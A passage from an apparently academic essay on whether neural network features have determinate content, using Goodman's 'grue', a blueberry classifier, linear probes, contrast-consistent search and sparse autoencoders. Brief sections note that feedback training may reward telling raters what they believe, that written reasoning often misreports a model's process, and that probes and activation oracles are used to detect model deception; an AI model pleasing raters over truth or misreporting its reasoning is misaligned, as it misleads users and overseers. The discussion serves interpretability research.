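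Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem was asymmetric dependence. On his theory, a concept stands for the things with which it is lawfully correlated, provided that its correlations with anything else depend on that correlation and not the reverse. For example, a mule painted to look like a zebra can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras make that person think of zebras.

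This makes the unit's response to blue patches under the yellow lamp an error, as desired. Those patches activate the unit only because they give the camera the same colour values as green patches do, so if green patches stopped activating it, the blue ones would stop too. But if someone corrected the camera for yellow light, only the blue patches would stop activating the unit. The response to blue patches therefore depends on the response to green ones, but not vice versa.

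Applied again, asymmetric dependence selects a label about the camera's values over "green", which is not the result most interpreters would like. Green patches activate the unit only because they produce certain values in the camera. A filter over the lens could stop green patches from producing those values, but the same values, fed in by cable, would still activate the unit. The measure of definition length also favoured a label about the camera's values in the discussion of Lewis.

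"Grue" fails Fodor's test if the law has to hold at all dates, because grue patches first examined after 2029 do not activate the unit. But any law about the classifier needs a clause about normal conditions, since a cracked lens would also disrupt the correlation between green and the unit's activation. A defender of "grue" can add "first examined before 2030" to that clause. One can reasonably reply that an intact lens belongs in the clause and a date does not, but this reply requires a view about which properties belong in laws, and Lewis used natural properties to provide one.

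### What training selected

Teleological theories of content appeal to functions rather than simply to normal conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Natural selection favoured these neurons because their firing correlated with edges, so detecting edges is their function. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents. The theory therefore allows for error and does not count all of a neuron's responses equally.

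Networks do not evolve, but training adjusts each weight *w* to reduce the average penalty on the training examples:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_i)\right]$$

Here *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the network's answer to example *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the answer the developers marked as correct, ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch and η sets the step size. Goldstein and Levinstein note that mutations are random and these adjustments are not, but they don't think the difference matters to a theory of functions, since in both cases a process keeps what works.

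For the blueberry classifier, the formula contains the developers' answers and, through *ŷ<sub>i</sub>*, colour values. Every patch marked "unripe" was both green and grue, so one can describe all of the training in either vocabulary without changing any of the numbers. The training record therefore does not show which property the unit has the function of detecting.

In a later blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for more than a record. They say that selection must have favoured a state *because* carrying its information helped. One could argue that the unit helped because the patches were green, since green blueberries are unripe whenever someone first examines them. Training would have produced the same weights if only the patches' dates had been different, but not if only their colours had been.

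The argument is good, but like the comparison with the repainted patch, it varies colour and date separately instead of holding grueness fixed. Preferring this way of comparing cases requires a standard for which properties explain things. Biologists and engineers routinely use such a standard, and a teleological theory can adopt it. But the standard favours some properties over others, so the theory still relies on naturalness as part of good explanation.

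More training doesn't remove the need for this standard. If the developers retrained the classifier in 2035 on newly examined patches, the training data would distinguish green from grue, but the new training history would still fit a version of "grue" dated 2040.

An experiment with the board game Othello has the same structure, with an opening move in place of a date. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers changed the activations that encoded a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Othello has four possible opening moves. In one test, the researchers left all the games that began with one particular opening move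 out of the training data, and the model did just as well on those games as on the others.

Suppose a feature in that model has the label "this square is black". A deviant label is "this square is black in games with the three familiar openings, and white in games with the fourth". The two labels agree on every game in training, so both fit the history of selection. The model's success with the fourth opening supports the ordinary label, because under the deviant one the model would choose legal moves while misrepresenting the board. A sceptic could reinterpret the later stages of the computation so that the errors cancel out. To reject that reinterpretation, one has to say that it explains the model's success less well.

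Some of the uncertainty about functions arises even when all the candidate properties are ordinary. Toads have a neural state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Karen Neander takes the state to represent small, dark, moving objects. Another theorist could cite the benefit to the toad and say that the state represents flies, or food. The choice between "green" and "unripe" for the blueberry unit is similar. Both properties seem reasonably natural, so ranking properties by naturalness may not settle the choice.

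The same choice arises for chatbots. Companies further train many language models on human feedback: people rank the model's answers, and training rewards answers like those they preferred. Because truthfulness is one of the ranking standards, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, and that its success then depends on how the world is. But true answers earned the same reward as answers the raters believed only when the raters were right, and otherwise the believed answers did better. A strict reading of the training history might therefore give the model the function of producing what raters believe. One can reply that the raters were trying to reward truth, but this reply relies on their intentions as well as on selection.

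Both pairs of philosophers mainly ask whether language models represent anything, not how to choose between rival contents, but their arguments still bear on indeterminacy. Goldstein and Levinstein say that matching structures don't settle what a representation refers to, because several sets of properties could share one structure, and they suggest adding other conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a network of mutually coherent representations is not enough either, since indefinitely many such networks are possible and something has to tie one of them to our world. The causal and historical links they add are a reasonable answer to permutations, but they still need the standard of explanation to deal with "grue".

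### Norms of good reasoning

According to Chalmers, information works well as a basis for the content of perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better but often leave content indeterminate, so philosophers increasingly combine the two. One of his examples is J. Robert G. Williams, who turned Lewis's eligibility into a procedure. In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams explains the content of perception by functions and the content of thought by a theory of interpretation. On this theory, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes their beliefs and actions most reasonable. Williams thus uses norms of good reasoning to select the interpretation, where Lewis used naturalness.

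Whether this excludes "grue" depends on what the norms require. Suppose a jeweller examines many emeralds before 2030 and finds them all green. Call this evidence *E*, the hypothesis that all emeralds are green *G*, and the hypothesis that they are all grue *R*. Each hypothesis implies that every emerald examined so far would be green, so *P(E | G)* and *P(E | R)* are both 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

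$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}$$

If the jeweller is 90 times as confident of *G* as of *R* after examining the emeralds, they must have been 90 times as confident of *G* before examining any. Norms of consistency allow this starting point, but they also allow being 90 times as confident of *R* as of *G*. The principle that people act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true also allows both, since Lewis showed that one can change someone's beliefs and desires together and their actions will still fit the principle.

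The theory therefore needs a more substantial norm, which says that a reasonable person starts out more confident of *G*. With this norm, the theory does exclude "grue". Suppose the jeweller says, "The next emerald will be green", about a stone that nobody will examine until 2031. If "green" meant grue, the jeweller would be predicting a blue stone after seeing only green ones, which would be unreasonable.

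Someone may then ask why it is reasonable to generalise from green and not from grue. One answer is that green is more natural, but this brings naturalness back into the theory. A second is that reason simply requires it. This avoids Lewis's claim about real similarity, but the theory still contains a privileged set of properties, such as Weatherson's epistemically natural ones. A third is that people do reason this way, but this would make content relative to a community. The second answer seems the best of the three. It doesn't explain why reason favours green, but it adds no new mystery, because an account of good reasoning has to distinguish green from grue whether or not anyone uses it to explain content.

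None of this settles the content of the blueberry unit. The unit belongs to something like perception, so on Williams's theory its content would depend on its function, and "green" and "grue" fit that function equally well unless a standard of explanation distinguishes them.

A language model that works as an agent is a better candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into parts, write and test programs, and revise their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this by beliefs about the program and a desire to do what the user asked. But the user sets the goals, each session may begin without memory of the last, and small changes in a prompt can change the behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that the models have beliefs and desires, and they leave the question open. If a system's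 behaviour is too unstable to interpret as reasonable, the norms can't select one set of contents for it.

### Borrowing meaning from English

Most people have never considered how to rule out grue as the meaning of "green", yet their word means green. They learned it from other speakers, and it kept its meaning. Perhaps language models acquire meanings in the same way.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, defends this view using Saul Kripke's account of names. On that account, someone names a person, others learn the name, and each new speaker who intends to use it in the same way refers to the same person. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he argues that training can take the place of the speaker's intention, because developers build a model to use words as they are used in its training texts. He concludes that "Obama" in a model's output refers to Obama, and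 he extends the argument to words for kinds, such as "gold" and "money".

Green replies in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that this depends on a needlessly controversial theory and does not cover words such as "every" or "must", and he proposes a more direct argument. Someone who utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some grasp of its grammar has used Swahili words that mean the dog barks, even if the speaker doesn't know it. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would contain no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so on Green's view their words carry their usual meaning.

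Either argument implies that a language model that writes "green" in 2031 means green and not grue, as long as English speakers do. This rules out the deviant meaning without anyone having to compare the two properties. But the conclusion is about words in the model's output, and a feature inside the model is not a word, nor does any community use it to communicate.

One could extend the idea by saying that a feature gets its meaning from the word it makes the model produce. The blueberry classifier's feature would then mean "unripe", the word the classifier prints, and not "green". The extension may also fail for a feature that affects many words or none in particular. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's internal states are partly or wholly alien, because training rewarded tracking whatever was useful for prediction.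 A model could then write "green", and mean green by it, because of a feature that stood for something else.

Some recent methods put activations into words directly. Goldstein and Levinstein mention activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues described in 2026. These language models take neural activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. They can answer questions far removed from their training and have detected undesirable tendencies that developers introduced through further training.

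Suppose researchers trained an oracle on the blueberry unit before 2030, and it answered "green" whenever the unit was active. The answer would mean green, because the oracle defers to English, but it could still be wrong. If the unit stood for grue, the oracle could have had exactly the same training and given the same answer. An oracle's answers are useful evidence about what information an activation carries, but the oracle's deference to English does not extend to the activation itself, so it does not fix what the activation stands for.

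Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has a related weakness. Chalmers notes that it is in ordinary language and so comes "pre-interpreted", but that it often misreports the process that produced the answer. Deference settles what the sentences mean, but not whether they are true of the model's internal states.

English words also have to get their meanings from somewhere, and Koch recognises that some versions of his account push the question back to human language use. In Kripke's story about "gold", people point to some samples and decide to use the word for whatever is of the same kind. Any gold sample first examined before 2030 also belongs to the class of things that are gold if first examined before 2030 and silver otherwise, so "the same kind" has to exclude this class.

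Koch draws on the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who thinks that pointing to samples can fix a word's meaning whenever there are "relatively objective types", including social types as well as natural ones. Her condition is weaker than Lewis's, since it allows types such as money, which are far less natural than mass and charge. But it still counts some groupings as objective and others as not, so it relies on a form of naturalness to explain how a word first gets its meaning. Someone interpreting a network can ignore this if they take English for granted, as people do in almost every other kind of inquiry. Determining what a feature represents is then no harder than determining what an English word means, provided that something connects the feature with the word.

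### The interpreter's purpose

A pragmatist need not look for a connection of this kind, because pragmatists take the right label to be the one that best serves the person using it.

Suppose the grower uses the classifier on 1,000 patches first examined after 2029, 600 of them green and 400 blue, and trusts the hidden unit. If the unit is labelled "green", the grower takes an active unit to mean a green and therefore unripe berry, and makes no mistakes. If it is labelled "grue", the grower takes an active unit to mean a grue berry, which after 2029 would be blue and ripe, and so picks all 600 unripe berries and leaves all 400 ripe ones. A grower who used "grue" but knew that the unit was always wrong after 2029 could avoid these mistakes by reversing its output, but would have to check the date. The pragmatic rule therefore favours "green" over "grue", and for this grower it probably favours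 "unripe" over both.

Chalmers gives partly practical reasons for attributing goals and models of the world to AI systems. An algorithmic explanation may predict a system's behaviour better, but people find it harder to follow, and it may miss the system's reasons and useful generalisations. He therefore accepts more than one kind of explanation. His argument defends using such descriptions, but a pragmatist about content makes the stronger claim that a description is right because it is useful.

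The stronger claim avoids Lewis's hierarchy of properties by denying that a feature has one correct label for everyone. Whether an activation counts as an error then depends on who is using the feature. Suppose that a "deception" feature becomes active while a language model summarises a novel about a swindler. A developer who uses the feature to detect lies by the model would call this a false alarm, while a researcher who uses it to find texts about deceit would call it a correct detection. The pragmatist can accept both verdicts, which is sensible for many features.

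As with the grower's purpose, though, something has to make the developer's purpose about deception and not some deviant substitute. Appealing to usefulness would require a further purpose. The easiest answer is that the developer means by "deception" what English speakers mean by it, but then the pragmatist is relying on deference again.

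## Linearity, sparsity and short descriptions as substitutes

Interpretability researchers rarely appeal to natural properties, but they do have rules for choosing between candidate features. They prefer features that are directions in activation space, sets of features of which only a few are active at once, and features with short descriptions. These rules are formal and don't refer to green or to real similarity. If they excluded "grue", they could replace Lewis's theory without assuming that some properties are more natural than others.

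### Grue as an XOR

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers every feature networks use, from a weak version, which covers only some. The strong version seems to be false. For example, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The survey adds that finding a direction for one feature does not justify claiming that another feature has one.

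Another test is whether a linear probe could read the feature off the activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls this property linear accessibility and shows that requiring it changes how many features a model can hold.

Grue is a good test case because it combines two simpler properties. Call a thing early if someone first examined it before 1 January 2030. XOR is true when exactly one of two things is true, so among green and blue things, grue is the negation of "green XOR early":

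| Thing | Green? | Early? | Green XOR early? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, first examined in 2027 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Green, first examined in 2031 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Blue, first examined in 2027 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Blue, first examined in 2031 | no | no | no | yes |

Suppose a network has one direction for green, another for early, and nothing else. Let *g* and *e* be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A linear probe for grue would compute *w*<sub>1</sub>*g* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*e* + *c* and give a positive result for grue things and a negative one for the rest. The four rows of the table then require

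$$w_1 + w_2 + c > 0, \qquad w_1 + c < 0, \qquad w_2 + c < 0, \qquad c > 0$$

Adding the first and last conditions gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*c* > 0, and adding the middle two gives *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + 2*c* < 0. No probe can satisfy both. A probe can classify at most three of the four kinds of thing correctly, an accuracy of 75 per cent if they are equally common.

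If features must be linear, green counts as a feature of this network and grue does not. Goodman's symmetry does not undo this result, because the result depends on the activations and not on the interpreter's vocabulary. A network with directions only for grue and early would have no direction for green, whatever language its interpreter spoke. But the proof works only if the activations contain nothing beyond the two directions.

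### Probes that find XORs in a language model

In the blog post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) tested a claim by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind on a trained language model. Shah had suggested that when models linearly represent two features, they often linearly represent their XOR too, even with no obvious use for it. Marks thought this was absurd and set out to disprove it.

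The test used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, ran them all through Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, and recorded the layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Marks then trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the others.

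A linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice" and containing "not", although a model has little reason to compute this XOR. Marks got similar results for every XOR tried, including one for random text that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". If a model represented colours and dates in the same way, a probe could presumably find a direction for grue.

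As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they could not beat the 75 per cent baseline on their XOR, so high-dimensional activations alone do not explain the result. The result may not hold for every model. One commenter, using a different model and Amazon reviews, got over 90 per cent accuracy on two separate features and at most 75 per cent on their XOR, but had low confidence in this finding. Another reported that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, beat 75 per cent only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

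The XORs make it hard to explain why probes work on new kinds of input. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "green" using only things that are not early. "Green" and "green XOR early" coincide on those things but are opposites on early things. If both directions were equally strong, the probe would learn a mixture of them and do no better than guessing on early things. Real probes often do much better. Marks's probe for true statements, trained on statements beginning "Alice:", worked well on those beginning "Bob:", although probes transferred less well from ordinary statements to negated ones.

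The most likely explanation is that the simpler features are more salient, meaning the activations vary more along their directions. In Marks's data, the direction of greatest variation separated statements with and without "not", and the third greatest separated Alice from Bob. The XOR of the two became visible only from the sixth direction onwards.

### Why XORs are readable but weak

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes one way this could happen. Newgas trained a small network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units to compute AND for every pair of 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which were on at a time. In the trained network, each unit gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern. So for any two inputs there are four kinds of unit, depending on which weight each input gets.

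Suppose that two of the inputs are "green" and "early", and ignore the other 98. Three of the four kinds of unit compute

$$P = \max(0,\; 0.1g - 0.25e + 0.05)$$
$$Q = \max(0,\; -0.25g + 0.1e + 0.05)$$
$$R = \max(0,\; -0.25g - 0.25e + 0.05)$$

and a weighted sum of these gives the XOR:

| *g* | *e* | *P* | *Q* | *R* | (20/3)(*P* + *Q*) − (40/3)*R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
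| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

Subtracting the last column from 1 gives a linear probe for grue, although the network learned only to compute AND and has no unit devoted to grue. In the full network, the other inputs add noise, but a probe can reduce this noise by averaging over many units of each kind.

A probe needs larger weights to read the XOR than to read green. A probe for green can put weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3 on the four kinds of unit. The squares of these weights add up to about 46, compared with about 267 for the XOR. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe, so a probe whose training data fit both properties will tend to read green. Newgas notes that a different penalty and different settings can reverse the preference, but expects one of the two directions to be favoured.

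This is a better reason to prefer green than linearity alone, and it still doesn't appeal to natural properties. But it depends on ranking features by salience, and the most salient feature in a network can be one that nobody would want.

### A test for truth that any property passes

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for finding knowledge inside a language model without using statements labelled true or false. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) bases the method on the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share.

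For each question, the researcher writes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe reads the model's activations on each text and outputs a probability, *p*<sup>+</sup> for the "yes" text and *p*<sup>−</sup> for the "no" text. Training minimises the total, over all the questions, of

$$\left[p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right]^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement.

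Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies this test perfectly. Let *h* be 1 for the questions that have the property and 0 for the others, and take a probe with *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h*. Then

$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h, 1 - h)^2 = 0 + 0$$

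because *h* is either 0 or 1. No probe can score lower than zero, so the test gives no reason to prefer truth to, say, whether the question has an even number of letters. One could also choose the property of having "yes" as the right answer if someone first asks the question before 2030, and "no" otherwise. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the score, starts from any probe and constructs another that has the same score and sorts the questions in any way one likes.

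The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that a linear probe can express all of them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data all fell to 50 per cent accuracy on the reviews. The standard methods and many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, detected the added word instead.

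In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods detected her opinion instead of the tone of the review. In another, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers about companies, but did relatively well on other topics. Even ordinary changes in wording affected the results, since adding an instruction to interpret each question literally raised accuracy on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

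In these experiments the methods mostly picked up the most prominent feature, which is not reliably the one an interpreter is looking for. The more prominent feature is "green" rather than "grue" in Newgas's network, and "banana" rather than the tone of the review in Chinchilla.

Rejecting every feature with the form of an XOR, in order to exclude deviant ones, would also exclude truth. The sentence "The sentiment of this review is positive" is true if its final word matches the review, so its truth is the negation of "positive review XOR the word 'positive'", which has the same form as grue. A commenter on Marks's post made this point and suggested that some XORs are basic features for a model because they are so useful to it. We cannot identify those XORs by their logical form.

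Chinchilla and LLaMA-2 are several generations old, so results from them may not carry over to current models, but the theorems do not depend on the model. Farquhar and colleagues also expected more sophisticated consistency tests to fail, because a capable model can represent what Alice or a political party believes, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

### Few features at a time

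Sparse autoencoders impose a different restriction. Their training penalises poor reconstruction and also includes a sparsity penalty, which discourages feature activity. A popular variant, TopK, drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features for each input.

Sparsity cannot distinguish green from grue on the blueberry classifier's original patches, because among patches from before 2030, every green one is also grue and no blue one is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without additional assumptions.

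Sparsity can favour combinations over simple properties even when the properties occur separately. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, needs two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square".

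Description length gives a more complete accounting because it also charges for the dictionary. Suppose each direction takes 800 bits to write down, and each active feature takes 8 bits for its strength plus whatever it takes to identify it:

| | Six separate features | Nine combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 6 × 800 = 4,800 bits | 9 × 800 = 7,200 bits |
| Identifying the active features | log<sub>2</sub> 15 ≈ 3.9 bits | log<sub>2</sub> 9 ≈ 3.2 bits |
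| Strengths | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Total for *n* inputs | 4,800 + 19.9*n* | 7,200 + 11.2*n* |

There are 15 ways to choose two features from six. The separate features give the shorter description for up to 274 inputs, and the combinations do for more than that. The network is the same in both cases, so on this measure the right features depend on how much data the researcher wants to describe.

The effect on grue is worse. Suppose a network represents colour and date, and an SAE learns one feature for each combination: early green, late green, early blue and late blue. Green is then "early green or late green", and grue is "early green or late blue". Both descriptions use two features and one "or", so green loses the advantage it had when it was a single direction.

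Leask and colleagues found that real SAEs do learn combinations. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse until the researchers removed similar features from the smaller SAE, because both sets carried the same information.

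Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several in the smaller ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To break down such features, the researchers trained further SAEs on the directions in an SAE's dictionary. A feature for Einstein, for example, divided into several features, including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be divided further. They are unsure whether such units exist, and recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using the one that suits the task.

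### Different seeds, different features

Even at a fixed size, training does not produce a unique dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and they differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

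The features of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, using an algorithm that makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once comparing the directions that detect features and once comparing the directions that reconstruct them. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. Among nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in a given one had no counterpart in any other. Two SAEs trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30 per cent.

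The features without counterparts scored lower on average in automated labelling, but many had good labels, so they were not just noise. One, with a score of 0.87, detected abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, detected small groups of characters inside longer words.

The instability depends partly on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features were shared, but they used smaller SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty are more stable than TopK SAEs, which they used for most of their tests. Longer training also increased the overlap.

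Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAE dictionaries overlapped less. This counts against one defence of SAEs, that the network has more features than one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different selection of real ones. That defence fits the good labels, but if it were right, larger dictionaries should share more features. Paulo and Belrose think an SAE's features are best treated as one useful way of dividing up the activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses. The activation penalty therefore narrows the choice of vehicles but leaves more than one option.

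### Sparse features in random networks

Random networks provide a control for SAEs too. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had the models' weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

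For each SAE, the researchers sampled 100 features, had a language model write labels for them and scored the labels by fuzzing, the test in which a judge decides whether marked tokens fit a label. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance.

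The control suggests that random networks do so well because they start with the same vector for a word every time. A random network will usually process the vector for "bridge" in a similar way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that detects the word. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few different tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features.

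The overlap does not appear in every model. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one of single-layer language models and one of chess-playing models, in which trained networks did clearly better. They recommend keeping the usual scores but adding random baselines and measures of how abstract a feature is.

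Researchers were still studying these questions in 2026. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examined whether SAEs beat random baselines. Three more papers followed in October. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* argued that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reported that SAE features have hidden redundancy and often have multiple hidden meanings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposed a theory of the indivisible units that Leask and colleagues had failed to find. Researchers still use SAEs routinely but have not agreed that any version finds a network's one true set of features.

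### Short descriptions, but in which language?

If sparsity does not settle the choice, we could pick the shortest label, but which label is shortest depends on the language. Suppose an English speaker's language has 1,024 words, so that each word takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits. "Green" takes 10 bits, and grue has to be described as "green if early, otherwise blue", which takes 50. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "grue" takes 10 bits and green has to be described as "grue if early, otherwise bleen", which takes 50, so each speaker finds their own word simpler by 40 bits.

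A standard result in information theory limits the damage. If *K<sub>A</sub>(x)* and *K<sub>B</sub>(x)* are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of *x* in two general-purpose languages, then

$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

where *c* depends on the languages but not on *x*, because one can always add a translation manual of fixed length. With enough data, the choice of language becomes unimportant.

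This works well for claims about when a unit is active. Suppose both interpreters describe the blueberry unit's activity on 2,000 patches, half of them first examined after 2029, by giving a rule and a list of exceptions. Identifying each exception among the 2,000 patches takes about 11 bits. "Active on grue things" has 1,000 exceptions, so it needs about 11,000 bits more than "active on green things". The word "grue" is only 40 bits shorter than "green" in the grue speaker's language, so both interpreters accept "green".

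More patches cannot, however, settle what the unit stands for. Both interpreters now agree on the activations and describe them in the same way. Adding "and it stands for green" takes 10 bits in the English speaker's language and 50 in the grue speaker's, while the lengths are reversed for "and it stands for grue". Neither claim shortens the description of the activations, so the 40 bits that were negligible before are now the only difference between the two labels, and they depend entirely on the interpreter's language. One could add a penalty for each mistake the unit makes, but this would also favour labels tailored to whatever the unit does.

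The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses grue in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). On his account, lacking a word for green makes descriptions longer by a roughly constant factor but does not affect how quickly they grow as a problem gets larger. He does not claim this solves the riddle. He compares a language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words to a programming language that has some peculiar formula built in but no multiplication. He thinks such a language fits the world poorly, and he regards why it does so as a question about the world rather than about words. This is close to Lewis's view, although Aaronson offers no theory of natural properties.

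Scorzato proposes comparing theories only in terms of quantities that scientists can measure directly. This favours green over grue only if one can say which measurements are direct without relying on a preference for green. A light meter can detect green, while an instrument for detecting grue would also need a record of when people first examined things. But someone could put the meter and the record in a sealed box with a lamp that comes on for grue things, and one would then need a reason to deny that the box measures grue directly. Scientific practice may well provide a standard for which measurements are direct, but the length of the description does not.

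### The network's own coordinates

An interpreter might avoid human vocabularies by measuring the length of a description in a language whose basic words are the activations of individual units. A short description would combine only a few activations, using simple weights. The language would depend on the network and not on the interpreter.

Not every part of a language model has a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, reads from and adds to a shared vector called the residual stream. This vector has no privileged basis, unlike the activations of neurons inside a layer, so there is no reason to expect features to line up with its individual coordinates. Many researchers train SAEs on the residual stream, where anyone who wanted to rely on a set of axes would first have to choose one.

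In the blueberry classifier, the coordinates are clear. Suppose, as before, that the hidden unit is active when 0.9 times the camera's green reading minus 0.7 times its blue reading is greater than 0.1. This description is very short, and the same terms can't describe grue because the classifier receives no dates. Describing the unit in the network's own terms therefore seems to exclude grue without appealing to natural properties.

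It also excludes green, if green is a property of berries. The formula refers only to two numbers, and how they relate to berries depends on the camera. A second camera could have a clock that swaps its green and blue wires at the start of 2030. If this camera photographs each patch when someone first examines the patch, an identical classifier attached to it would have the same weights and the same short formula, but its hidden unit would be active on grue patches, whether or not they are green. Any measure of simplicity that depends only on the network therefore gives both classifiers the same score.

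With the ordinary camera, we can say that the formula responds to green, because we know how the camera works. But the length of the formula has no bearing on our original question of whether the unit also stands for green. Similarly, if a researcher finds a feature that is linear, sparse and stable across seeds and labels it "deception", these properties are good evidence that the network contains a real pattern to label. They do not determine whether the feature stands for deception in general or only for deception in the kinds of conversation the researcher collected.

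## Deriving natural concepts from the data and the world

No measure computed from the network alone can separate green from grue, which is a reason to look at the data the network learns from and the world that produced the data. Researchers have tried in several ways to state mathematically which concepts a good learner would find there. If one of these attempts singled out green, we could derive green's naturalness, which Lewis assumed.

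### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one learner can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain the observations with different latents, variables that neither learner observes directly. For example, a coin's bias is a latent that explains a run of flips.

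Wentworth and Lorell split the observations into parts, here *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and call a latent Λ natural if

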